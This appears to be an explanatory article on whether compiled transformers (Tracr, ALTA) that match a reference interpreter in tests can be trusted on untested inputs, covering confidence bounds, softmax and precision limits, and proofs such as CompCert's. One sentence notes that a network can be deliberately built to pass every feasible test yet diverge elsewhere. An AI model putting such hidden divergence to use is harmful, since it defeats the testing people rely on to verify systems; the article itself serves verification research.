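# Whether a compiled transformer that matches its reference evaluator in tests can be trusted on other inputs

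## What a match on tested inputs can show

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and computes an output at each position. Large language models are transformers whose weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, come from training on examples. A compiled transformer instead gets its weights from a compiler, which calculates them from a program, without training data, so that the transformer carries out that program. Its makers usually check it against a reference evaluator, a trusted implementation of the same program, most often an ordinary interpreter. They run both on the same generated inputs and look for a counterexample, an input on which the two disagree. Software engineers call this differential testing.

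Suppose a compiled transformer matches its reference evaluator on thousands of test inputs. How well this supports a match on untested inputs depends on how the testers chose the inputs, where the transformer will be used, and what they know about it besides its test results.

### How a program becomes a transformer

Each symbol in the input is a token, which is a word or piece of a word in a language model and may be a single letter or digit in a small one. The network turns each token and its position into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions. At each position, an attention layer scores the available positions against a matching rule and blends their information, giving the best matches the most weight. Feed-forward layers combine the information at each position separately. Every layer adds its result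 to the residual stream, a running record that later layers can use. The network then scores the possible outputs and returns the highest-scoring one.

The blending comes from softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. Theorists often replace it with hard attention, which uses only the best-matching positions, because the network is then much easier to read as a program. *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies a restricted transformer that can be read almost literally as a program. In that transformer, attention either copies a value from one selected position or adds up the values at all matching positions, and each feed-forward layer is a lookup table.

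RASP is a small programming language made of operations like these. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how RASP programs are compiled. Operations on single positions become feed-forward weights, and a heuristic assigns the components to layers. The program's variables occupy perpendicular directions of the residual stream, so writing one does not disturb another.

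A program can mark every b that comes right after an a in two steps. An attention step fetches the previous letter, then a feed-forward layer looks up the pair of previous and current letters and outputs yes for (a, b) and no for anything else. The string "aab" therefore gives no, no, yes. The reference evaluator is a line or two of Python. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) has two RASP versions of the program, one with a joint rule for the pair and one that combines separate tests for "previous is a" and "current is b". The paper compiles both with Tracr, a compiler for RASP, and reports no mismatch between them on any of the 30 strings of a's and b's of length one to four, which have 98 positions in total.

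A compiled network makes sense where the hardware or software environment accepts only a network, such as a fixed accelerator chip or a sandbox that forbids other code, or where one model has to mix learned and exact parts. There the network replaces code that somebody could have tested or proved by ordinary means. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) acknowledges that where a system can pause and call a Python interpreter, doing so is straightforward and adds nothing to the weights. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small networks from plain-language specifications and then proved most of them exact on a stated domain, but they also acknowledge that for a stand-alone rule the program itself is simpler.

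### Three claims that sound alike

"The network matches the interpreter" can mean any of the following.

- The two agreed on every input that the testers tried. This is tested equivalence, and it is a fact about those inputs only.
- The two rarely disagree on inputs from the test distribution, the probability distribution from which the testers drew their inputs. This is a statistical claim, and it comes with a number and a confidence level.
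- The two agree on every input of a stated domain. This is proved equivalence, and it takes either a run through the whole domain or an argument that covers it.

The check on 30 strings settled agreement over a whole domain because it covered every input in that domain. This was feasible because the domain is tiny. Allowing strings of up to 30 letters would give more than two billion cases. The card-number checksum in *Spec2Weights* takes sixteen decimal digits, so it has 10^16 possible inputs, and testing them all at a million runs per second would take about 317 years. On domains of that size, testers have to sample unless they have a cleverer argument than running every input.

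A perfect score on a random sample does not prove equivalence, though the two are easily confused. Lee and colleagues report a learned counting program that answered every sampled test correctly and then failed on an input of a kind its training rules allowed.

### The bound after a clean run

The statistical claim has an exact form, and deriving it takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that an input drawn from the test distribution is a counterexample. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has just seen n passes can ask how large p could be without making that result a surprise. Count it as a surprise if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest p that escapes this verdict satisfies

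(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.

Reliability engineers have long used this calculation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) starts from the same equation. It mentions the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which was tested in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand. If all 5,000 tests pass, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.00092 on the probability of failure at 99% confidence, just under the claimed 0.001.

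Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 20,000 random inputs to measure what testing can miss. If a network passes all 20,000, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.00015. With 10^16 equally likely inputs, that bound still allows about 1.5 trillion wrong answers.

| Clean random tests | Upper bound on the error rate (95%) | Wrong answers this allows among 10^16 equally likely inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 30 trillion |
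| 20,000 | 0.00015 | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 30 billion |
| 1 billion | 0.000000003 | 30 million |

The right-hand column gives an upper limit. The true number may well be zero, and the test result is no evidence that it is anywhere near the limit. But the test cannot distinguish a perfect network from one with a small fault. A network that errs on one input in 100,000 has an 82% chance of passing 20,000 random tests, and on this domain it would be wrong on 100 billion inputs.

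Even random changes to a network can introduce faults that tests miss. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single weights at random in four of their networks and used proofs to decide which changes broke exactness. Of the 567 that did, 20,000 random tests missed 42. For the checksum network, the tests missed 12 of 51. The networks were small and the changes crude, so these percentages should not be used to estimate how often tests miss compiler bugs, but they do show that a network can pass 20,000 random tests and still have a fault.

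Doubling the number of random tests only halves the bound on the error rate. To push the bound below one wrong answer in a domain of N equally likely inputs, a tester needs about 3N random tests, three times as many as it takes to try every input once. Random testing therefore never becomes a proof. If the domain is small enough to run that many tests, trying every input takes less work and shows whether the transformer matches the evaluator on all of them.

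The derivation also assumes that the tests are independent. A transformer that keeps no state between inputs meets this condition if the inputs are drawn independently, but a generator that makes each new input by altering the last one does not provide n separate pieces of evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. The count must also restart after a repair. In the nuclear setting, engineers who find a failure correct the software and retest it from scratch. A compiler developer who fixes a bug and reruns the same 20,000 inputs has learned much less than the formula suggests.

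*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which discusses how many random cases a test of an AI system needs, uses a textbook interval around the observed failure rate. The interval narrows as that rate falls. It can be used when testing has produced some failures, but when there are none its width is zero, so the sample would seem to show with certainty that the system never fails.

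### When use differs from testing

Everything so far applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 lists as the first assumption behind statistical testing that test inputs are drawn in the same way as real ones. For a compiled transformer this will often be false, because testers like uniform random inputs, which are easy to generate, while real inputs cluster.

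If the difference between use and testing is limited, a weaker bound still holds. Suppose that no input is more than R times as likely in use as it was in testing. The error rate in use is the sum of the probabilities of all the counterexamples in use. Each of these is at most R times the corresponding probability in testing, so the error rate in use is at most R times the error rate in testing. After 20,000 tests with no mismatches, the bound for R = 10 is 0.0015. When R is about 6,700 or more, the bound is useless because it is at least 1.

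Ratios of that size are not unusual. If a shop uses the checksum network only on cards from one issuer, whose numbers all start with the same six digits and are otherwise arbitrary, each of those numbers is a million times as likely there as under uniform testing. Among 20,000 uniform test strings, the expected number with those first six digits is 0.02, so the tests very likely included no input of the kind the network receives in the shop.

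Bishop and Povyakalo prove the corresponding result for classes of input. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, which gives a 95% bound of about 0.001. One rare class received only six of the tests. If that class makes up 10.2% of real use instead of the 0.2% the testers assumed, the ratio is 51 and the simple bound rises to 0.051 (an exact numerical solution gives 0.040). Adding 300 tests to that class beforehand, a 10% increase in testing, would have kept the bound near 0.0022. Testing rare classes far beyond their expected share protects against the same problem in compiled transformers, provided the tests within each class resemble real use of that class. They may not, because a class can contain a rare subclass that the tests miss.

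*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes re-weighting the results of existing test collections to match the expected mix of classes. This is useful for estimating a failure rate when the tests found failures. If they found none, the estimate stays at zero and only the upper bound on the failure rate changes.

For inputs that the tests could never have drawn, R is infinite and there is no bound. A network that matches its evaluator on a million random strings of at most four letters could still behave in any way on strings of five. Extending the result to longer strings requires some further fact about the network.

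### Where testing runs out

The classic argument about the limits of reliability testing comes from aviation software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a typical requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and asked how long a system would have to run to observe that rate. The mean time to failure is 10^10 hours, so testing would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies in parallel. At ten inputs per second, the requirement means a failure rate of 2.8 × 10^−15 per input. They also considered repairing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement, but for one program in their data, the fitted trend implied that finding the last bug that mattered would alone take 340,000 years. They quote the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood,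 who said that even if a system had reached such a level, nobody could confirm it in acceptable time. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general case against validating ultra-high reliability by testing.

The part of this argument about how long testing takes applies less to compiled transformers. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A reference evaluator removes most of that checking time. A small network that runs in large batches could plausibly pass a billion tests in a reasonable time. The rest of the argument still applies, because the number of tests must grow in proportion to the reliability one wants to claim.

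They also rejected a popular way around this problem, which was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and assume that the versions fail independently. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Differential testing has a similar weakness, because the compiled network and the reference evaluator start from the same program, and often from the same person's understanding of the task. If the program is wrong, both are wrong in the same way, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

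### What knowledge of structure adds

The main reply to Butler and Finelli is that testers usually know something about a system's structure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that useful quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, use structure to bound the failure rate of a whole system from tests on its components, without assuming that the components fail independently. For example, suppose three components vote, and at least two must fail together to cause a wrong result. If each passes 10,000 tests, the worst case is a fault shared by two of them, and the bound equals that from 20,000 tests of the complete system. This helps when nobody can assemble the whole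 system for testing, but it doesn't improve the bound by orders of magnitude, since it takes 30,000 component tests to match 20,000 tests of the complete system.

Knowing a program's structure can also help when its use differs from the tests. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) rescales a reliability bound according to how often each segment of the program's code runs, and in some cases obtains a bound that holds for any change of use. How to apply this to a transformer is not obvious, because a transformer performs much the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever the input. One would have to record something else, such as which entries of its lookup tables the tests used.

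Tests show much more when the network's structure reduces the number of distinct cases. If someone can show from the weights that the output of the program that marks a b after an a depends, at each position, only on the current letter and the one before it, then there are six cases (two current letters, each preceded by an a, a b or the start of the string), and six checks cover every string the network accepts. This relies on proving that nothing else affects the output, which is easy under hard attention. Softmax leaves some weight on every other position, so the proof must also show that these weights never combine to change the answer.

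The same test score supports the same bound for a compiled network and a trained one, but there is more reason to expect the compiled network to be correct on other inputs, because its weights are built from rules that cover those inputs too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks to give the day of the week for dates from 1900 to 2099, and several training settings scored 99.9% or better on held-out dates from those two centuries. On the other centuries between 1600 and 2399, for which the training data did not determine the answers, the final networks got between 6.7% and 15.4% right, where guessing would give 14.3%. A network of the same design, with weights that a language model wrote from the calendar rules, was right on every date in the full range after the researchers corrected one constant.

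Before that correction, the network was off by one day on every date. The first test would catch an error this large, but the random weight changes described above show that faults in constructed weights can also be nearly undetectable. A compiled network can be trusted on untested inputs to the extent that its compiler can. If the compiler mishandles an operation on long sequences, every network it produces from a program using that operation may have the same error, and tests on short sequences will still pass. Someone can also deliberately build a network that passes every feasible test but differs from its reference evaluator on other inputs.

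### What a proof has to fix

A proof of equivalence can show that the compiled transformer matches its reference evaluator on untested inputs, which no sample of tests can show. But it establishes only the statement it proves, and a phrase like "we verified the transformer" leaves four parts of that statement unspecified.

What a match shows depends partly on which object was tested. Lee and colleagues separately evaluate a trained network with softened choices, the same network with its choices made discrete, and the Python code extracted from it. In one of their addition experiments, the soft network got 90.5% of its answers entirely right, while the program extracted from the same checkpoint got the answer digits right in 14.2% of cases. For a compiled transformer, the object tested could be either an idealised model with hard attention or the softmax network that will actually run.

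The proof also needs a reference, but an interpreter can contain bugs and a written specification can be out of date. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a certificate (a checkable proof that a network is right on a whole domain) is just as easy to obtain for last year's tax schedule as for the current one.

A claim of correctness also applies only within a domain, defined by the alphabet, the maximum length and any conditions on what counts as a valid input. A calendar network proved correct for the years 1600 to 2399 will still return some weekday for a date in 2400, with no sign that the proof doesn't cover that date.

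The remaining choice is the arithmetic. Proofs are easiest over exact integers or fractions, but hardware rounds, so the result can depend on the number format and the order of additions. One network in *Spec2Weights* computes shortest paths exactly in 32-bit arithmetic for every distance up to 4,096, but the same weights give a wrong answer at the first step in either of the two common 16-bit formats.

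## Tracr and ALTA, which compile programs into transformer weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a RASP compiler of the same name, built at Google DeepMind for research on interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. A method that claims to find the algorithm inside a trained network is hard to check, because nobody knows what the algorithm is. In a compiled network, the algorithm is the program given to the compiler, provided the transformer really follows it. ALTA, a later compiler from Google DeepMind and Google, adds loops and comes with its own interpreter. The papers on both tools explain why the construction should work, but they prove only small parts of it and test the rest, so the weights cannot be assumed to be correct by construction.

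### Select and aggregate

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP in 2021. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Of the two built-in variables, tokens holds the input symbols and indices holds the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Information moves between positions in two steps, which together correspond to an attention head (one of the units in an attention layer). Select compares each pair of positions and records yes or no in a table. For each position, Aggregate then averages a variable's values over the positions marked yes in that position's row. If the variable holds 10, 20 and 30 and the row has yes for the first two positions, the result is 15. If the row has yes for only one position, the result is a copy of the value there.

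A two-line program can count how often the letter at each position occurs in the whole input:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

The operation selector_width counts the yes entries in each row. The program returns 2, 1, 2, 1 on "abac". Counting is slightly awkward for a transformer because the weights in an attention head always add up to one, so a head can average values but can't sum them.

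### From the counting program to weights

Tracr first traces the program into a graph, in which tokens feed into the table and the table feeds into the count. It then lists the values each variable could take, which it can do because the user must state the vocabulary and maximum input length when compiling. With the letters a, b and c and a maximum length of four, Tracr lists 0 to 4 as possible counts. A count of 0 never occurs, since every letter matches itself, but an unused value only wastes some space.

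Next, Tracr translates each operation separately. Each letter has its own direction in the residual stream, so the attention head can score a pair of positions 1 if their letters match and 0 if they don't. Every input must begin with a special start marker, which always scores 1 in this head. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100 before softmax, so if a letter occurs w times, the w matching positions and the marker share nearly all the weight, and each gets 1/(1 + w). The head reads a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else, so its output is x = 1/(1 + w). A feed-forward layer then computes the count, w = 1/x − 1. For each a in "abac", the marker and the two a's share the weight, so x is 1/3 and the count is 2.

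RASP allows a row with no yes entries, but softmax weights must sum to one. In ordinary selections, the marker gets half the score of a match, so it receives the most weight only if nothing else matches.

Tracr then assigns the pieces to layers, using the longest path from the input to each operation, and multiplies them out into weight matrices. The counting program needs one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. The result is a standard transformer except that it has no layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use.

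### Longer inputs weaken attention

Softmax only approximates a yes-or-no table, and the approximation gets worse as the input gets longer. Take a head that should copy a value from one position. Suppose that this position scores Δ higher than each of the n − 1 others. Softmax gives each position a weight proportional to e raised to its score. Relative to the right position, every other position counts for e^(−Δ), so the right one gets

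1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)).

If the error may be at most 1%, this weight must be at least 0.99, so (n − 1)e^(−Δ) can be at most 1/99, and the number of other positions, n − 1, can be at most e^Δ/99. With Δ = 10, e^Δ is about 22,026 and the limit is 222 other positions. The head would pass every test on strings of 200 letters but exceed the allowed error on strings of 300. With about 22,000 other positions, half the weight would be on the wrong ones.

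A 1% error need not change the final output. If a later layer only picks the largest value, the head can misplace almost half its attention weight before the answer changes. In the counting program, if m positions hold other letters, the head outputs 1/(1 + w + m·e^(−Δ)), and the feed-forward formula recovers w + m·e^(−Δ) instead of w. With Δ = 10, about 11,000 other letters add half a count, and beyond that, rounding to the nearest whole number gives the wrong answer.

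A larger gap easily fixes this, since Δ only has to grow by about 0.7 when the input length doubles. A gap of 100, Tracr's default in the counting head, would keep a copying head's error below 1% for more than 10^41 other positions. Using such a large gap depends on how the software computes softmax. The usual method subtracts the highest score first. Without that step, a score of 100 would require the number e^100, about 2.7 × 10^43, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic.

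Rounding can also help. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that a 32-bit softmax that subtracts the highest score first can implement hard attention exactly if one position's score exceeds the others by a sufficient margin. The other positions' weights become too small for the number format and round to zero. They would never reach zero in exact arithmetic, so the result depends on rounding. It also holds only for software that computes softmax in a specified way, which the paper says does not automatically include fused attention code, which merges several steps for speed. The proof assumes a single highest-scoring position, so it does not cover the counting head, which needs several positions to tie for the highest score.

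### How high the network can count

Even with perfect attention, the head's outputs for consecutive counts must be distinguishable. If k = 1 + w, the output is 1/k, and the next count gives 1/(k + 1). The difference is 1/(k(k + 1)), or roughly 1/k². It is about 0.009 at k = 10 and about one millionth at k = 1,000.

Number formats keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they eventually round two neighbouring fractions to the same number. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning that keeps eight significant binary digits, this first happens at 1/190 and 1/191. A letter that occurs 189 times then gets the same value as one that occurs 190 times, and no later layer can recover the difference. The other common 16-bit format keeps eleven binary digits and first rounds two neighbours to the same number at 1/1464 and 1/1465. In 32-bit arithmetic, this first happens at denominators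 above 11 million. These are best cases because they assume that the head computes its average exactly and rounds only once.

The feed-forward layer can fail earlier. It has to turn a fraction into a whole number, which requires sudden steps, but its units can only produce ramps. A ramp with a slope of 100 rises from 0 to 1 over an input range of 0.01, which is wider than the gap between 1/10 and 1/11. Steeper ramps need larger weights. Tracr's setting for the exactness of these layers defaults to 100, and its documentation warns that very large values can cause numerical problems. Someone who compiles the counting program for long inputs therefore has good reason to test high counts deliberately, because uniform random strings over a large alphabet would rarely contain any.

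### ALTA adds loops and an interpreter

In *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), a program consists of a set of variables, a set of attention heads and one function for the feed-forward layers. All layers share the same weights, so the language implements loops by repeating the same step in each layer. A program can stop when a chosen variable reaches a chosen value, or after a fixed number of layers.

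Their main example computes the parity of a string of 0s and 1s, which is whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s. Each position starts with its own symbol as its parity, and only the first position is marked as done. In each round, every position reads its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done and the position is not, the position combines the two parities and is marked as done. On the string 101, the parities start as 1, 0, 1. The second position holds 1 after the first round, and the third holds 0 after the second, so the string has an even number of 1s. A string of length N takes N − 1 rounds.

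ALTA's feed-forward step applies rules such as "if I am not done, my neighbour is done, and our parities are both 1, set my parity to 0". One hidden unit represents each rule. It counts the conditions that hold, subtracts one less than the number of conditions in the rule, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rule with four conditions gives 4 − 3 = 1 if all of them hold and 3 − 3 = 0 if one fails. Tracr instead builds a table of all combinations of inputs, which quickly becomes large. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs for Tracr and had to exclude those that used its two-input operation more than twice, because compiling them could take minutes. ALTA's program for SCAN, a benchmark for turning commands like "jump twice" into actions, has more than 10^60 possible combinations of variable values, yet the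 compiled feed-forward layer needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

The counting program could be written in ALTA without a loop. Each position would attend to the start symbol and every position with the same letter as its own, and average a number that is 1 at the start symbol and 0 elsewhere. The average is again 1/(1 + w). The programmer would then list buckets for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with a rule for each count.

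ALTA's interpreter runs the same program with named variables instead of vectors, so it is a reference evaluator. Shaw and colleagues state that, for well-formed programs, the compiled transformer matches the interpreter on all inputs "up to the limits of numerical approximation", but they do not calculate those limits. If an attention head that should copy one value has no match or several matches, its result is undefined. The interpreter raises an exception when a later step uses that result, whereas the transformer still returns some output. A tester who discards inputs that raise exceptions would never check the transformer's output on them.

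### Limits fixed at compile time

Both compilers need finite bounds before they can write any weights.

| Bound | Tracr | ALTA | Beyond the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input symbols | Vocabulary set by the user | Number of input values set by the programmer | The network has no weights for the symbol |
| Length | Maximum length set by the user | Number of positions, unless the program uses only relative positions | The network has no weights for the position |
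| Numbers | Values that Tracr works out from the vocabulary and length | Ranges and buckets set by the programmer | The value may fall into a neighbouring bucket |
| Repeated steps | No loops; the program fixes the depth | Halting rule or maximum number of layers | The computation stops early |

Bounds on symbols and length are fairly easy to enforce, because a wrapper can reject out-of-bounds inputs before they reach the network. Tracr passes both bounds to the encoder that prepares the input. However, its developers expect users to move the weights into other transformer implementations, and anyone who does so has to move the checks too.

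Programs that use numbers or loops can return wrong answers without any error. Suppose the largest count with a bucket in the ALTA counting program is 20. A letter that occurs 21 times gives 1/22, which the compiled network rounds to the nearest bucket, 1/21, so the answer is 20. The parity program fails similarly with 20 layers and a string of 40 symbols. It finishes only the first 21 positions, and the last position in the string still holds its own input symbol, which is the right answer for half of all strings. The interpreter also accepts a maximum number of layers. If a tester gives it the same limit as the compiled network, the two return the same wrong answers and match perfectly in differential testing.

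Some bounds come from the program itself. *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of RASP programs that Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer generated with a language model, includes a sorting program that separates equal numbers by adding a small amount to every number, depending on its position. The amount stays below a constant that the user supplies. If that constant is 1, the maximum length is 10, and the input has 6.0 in the first position and 5.5 in the last, the program compares 6.0 with 6.4 and puts the two numbers in the wrong order, as the interpreter would too.

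The sorting program printed by Lindner and colleagues contains a mistake that the comparison would also miss. It finds each number's place by counting the numbers less than or equal to it, which includes the number itself, so everything lands one place too far along. The version in *TracrBench* correctly uses "less than".

### Solutions that training does not find

Compilers can show that a transformer can carry out an algorithm even if training never produces it. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on strings of up to 20 symbols and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The trained transformers got some longer strings right but failed when a string had more 1s than any in training, while the compiled networks got every answer right. On SCAN, the compiled program solved every example, using up to 512 layers, while transformers trained with as many as 256 encoder and 256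 decoder layers did poorly on the difficult test sets.

To see why, Shaw and colleagues asked which parts of a program a training set really needs. They removed every rule and every condition that could go without changing an answer on the training set, and called what was left the minimal program. They compared three ways of computing parity:

- The loop described above, which uses numbered positions, loses everything that refers to positions beyond 20 and fails on longer strings.
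- A version of the loop that only looks one place to the left keeps all it needs and works at any length.
- A program that counts all the 1s in one step and then checks whether the total is even or odd loses its rules for totals above 20.

The researchers then trained the feed-forward layers on the interpreter's intermediate values, and these networks succeeded and failed on the same kinds of strings as the minimal programs. Networks trained only on inputs and answers behaved most like the program that counts in one step. That program needs the fewest layers, although its minimal version has 31 rules and the relative loop's has 7.

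A tester could apply the same procedure to a test set, although the paper does not use it this way. If removing a rule changes none of the test answers, the tests provide no evidence about that rule and would miss a compiler bug in it. For the program that counts in one step, the rule for 21 stays untested until the tests include a string with 21 ones, even if they already include a billion strings with fewer. Testers could therefore track which rules affect the test answers, much as conventional coverage tools track which lines of code run. Covering every rule would still not prove the compiled transformer correct, because a rule can work in one test and fail in another where the attention weights are slightly different.

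### Are compiled weights correct by construction?

Justifying the phrase would require a theorem that, for every program the compiler accepts and every input within the compiled bounds, the transformer gives the interpreter's output when it runs in a specified arithmetic. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof of a theorem of this general kind. For a transformer compiler, the proof would have to show that each operation is correct when its inputs are exact, that the layers run in a valid order, and that errors from softmax and rounding never grow large enough to change the result. It would also have to cover the compiler's code, which may differ from the construction in the paper.

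Shaw and colleagues establish the first of these for ALTA's feed-forward step. If all variables take whole-number values from fixed ranges and the input vector is exact, the step gives exactly the output the rules specify, because each sum in the arithmetic of conditions above is a whole number no greater than 1. Their two formal theorems are about training and concern whether the compiled feed-forward weights are a local optimum, in the limited sense that changing any single weight slightly makes the fit worse. For whole compiled models, they report test results, with perfect scores on parity, on samples of additions with 1 to 50 digits, and on SCAN.

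The feed-forward result doesn't cover inputs that are slightly off. If two of a rule's conditions come from attention and each arrives as 0.99 instead of 1, the unit outputs 0.98. Nothing in the layer restores this to 1, so errors can build up over many loops. With ALTA's default scale, also 100, the errors are so small that adding them to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic still gives 1. This is a good reason to expect the compiled networks to work, but it needs to be checked again for each type of arithmetic.

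Lindner and colleagues say that their attention weights are "very close" to the intended ones and that their layer assignment is correct, but they prove neither claim. RASP lets programs combine two selections with "and" or "or", and their only lemma shows that, apart from special cases, no choice of scores lets a single head compute "or". A head can compute "and" by adding the two scores, which gives 2 where both conditions hold and at most 1 elsewhere, so softmax picks out the 2s. An early draft got the "and" case wrong, and a reader pointed out the mistake in the *Tracr* discussion on the forum LessWrong. Adding the scores fails for "or" because positions scoring 1 should count as much as those scoring 2, but the multiplication by 100 leaves the positions scoring 1 with almost no weight. Tracr therefore leaves out most combined selections, and programmers have to rewrite them.

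Tracr's own tests are limited. One compiles four tiny programs for three symbols and a maximum input length of three, then compares each transformer with its RASP program on only the three single-symbol inputs. Other tests use hand-picked examples. The test file also forces 32-bit multiplication on Google's TPU chips, which use 16 bits by default, so passing these tests is little evidence of how the network behaves at that default precision.

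Tracr's documentation warns that the compiler can't detect every unsupported feature and that some cause silent errors. Thurnherr and Riesen encountered this problem on a larger scale, finding valid programs that made the compiler fail and a class of programs that it compiled incorrectly. They filtered these out with Tracr's built-in validator and test runs. They describe the incorrectly compiled programs as those that average non-categorical values (plain numbers) over more than one position. Lindner and colleagues instead apply the restriction to categorical values, which Tracr stores as one direction per value. Their version seems more likely to be right, because their main example averages numbers over many positions.

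Tracr's published code also omits some possible averages. According to the Tracr paper, the compiler's list of possible values always includes every value a variable can take. But for the average of a variable that is 0 or 1, the code lists only 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so it misses 2/3, the average of 1, 0 and 1. This does no harm if the average is the program's final output. If a later feed-forward layer has to convert the average into something else, however, the layer has no bucket for 2/3 and will presumably treat it as a neighbouring value. A test with a maximum length of two would not reveal the problem, because the list then contains every possible average.

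None of these problems affects the counting program, and in exact arithmetic one could prove its attention head correct in a few lines from the formulas above. A general theorem is harder to prove because errors pass through many layers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind. It gives a formula for how much to scale up the scores of a hard-attention transformer so that the softmax version gives the same outputs on all inputs up to length N, provided the network and inputs meet certain conditions. For a two-layer network with 16 dimensions in its residual stream and attention keys, 32 hidden units and inputs of up to 100 symbols, the formula requires a gap of about 63. Doubling the length adds only 1.4 to this, while each extra layer adds about 20, so a four-layer network would need slightly more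 than Tracr's 100. The formula is conservative, and a smaller gap may well be enough. Applying the theorem to Tracr would require proving that Tracr's networks meet its conditions. The theorem also assumes that the attention weights are exact, although it allows rounding in the rest of the network.

Another approach is to choose the network's dimensions so that rounding never occurs. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles a small trained language model into the weights of a larger one. It limits the width of each layer and the number of inputs to each unit so that the compiled calculations stay exact in the larger model's number format. A compiler for the counting program could similarly reject any maximum length at which two counts become indistinguishable.

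These arguments apply only to the weights as the compiler wrote them. Lindner and colleagues also used training to compress their sorting network into fewer dimensions. It remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's, apparently because it now stored each number's target position as a single quantity instead of using a separate direction for each position. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains an existing language model to reproduce the internal values of a compiled one. In both cases training has changed the weights, so a good test score is again the only evidence that they implement the program.

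## CompCert, Cedar and inference software, where a translation is proved or tested

Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote CompCert, a C compiler, and proved it correct in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Tracr and ALTA have no such theorem. Two other ways to gain trust in a translation take less work. Developers can leave the compiler unproved and prove each of its outputs correct, or they can prove properties of a simple model and test the production code against it. All three approaches leave something unproved, and programmers have found bugs in the unproved parts.

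### A theorem about every program

CompCert's theorem covers C programs that never do anything the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. If CompCert compiles such a program without reporting an error, the compiled version's observable behavior (its inputs and outputs, and whether it ever stops) is behavior that the definition of C allows for the original. This holds for every such program on every input, whether or not that input was tested. The theorem doesn't guarantee that CompCert will accept a given program, and it relies on formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, which could contain mistakes.

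Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. Each test program needed to have only one correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several options. Two correct compilers could produce different outputs from a program that relied on any of these. Csmith avoids them by analysing each program as it generates it and by adding run-time checks. Each program prints a checksum of its global variables. The researchers compiled it with several compilers and compared the checksums. If these differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

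"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of random testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In an experiment with a million random programs, LLVM 2.8 produced wrong code in only about two tests per million. A compiler with that error rate has a 96% chance of passing 20,000 random tests.

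Adding the random programs to the existing test suites hardly increased the share of GCC's and LLVM's code that was run, but the programs exposed bugs the suites had missed.

The program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed together, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs are in the optimisation stages, where compilers represent programs in very different ways. A compiled transformer and its interpreter also work very differently, so they are unlikely to share a bug in, say, softmax. But they share the source program, and because there are only two of them, a majority vote can't identify which one is wrong.

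In CompCert, the researchers found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. One affected the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled code returned false because it compared the numbers as unsigned. Two other bugs arose because the formal definition of the PowerPC instructions left out the size limit on a 16-bit field, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number too large for the field. The assembler, which turns instructions into machine code, caught the mistake.

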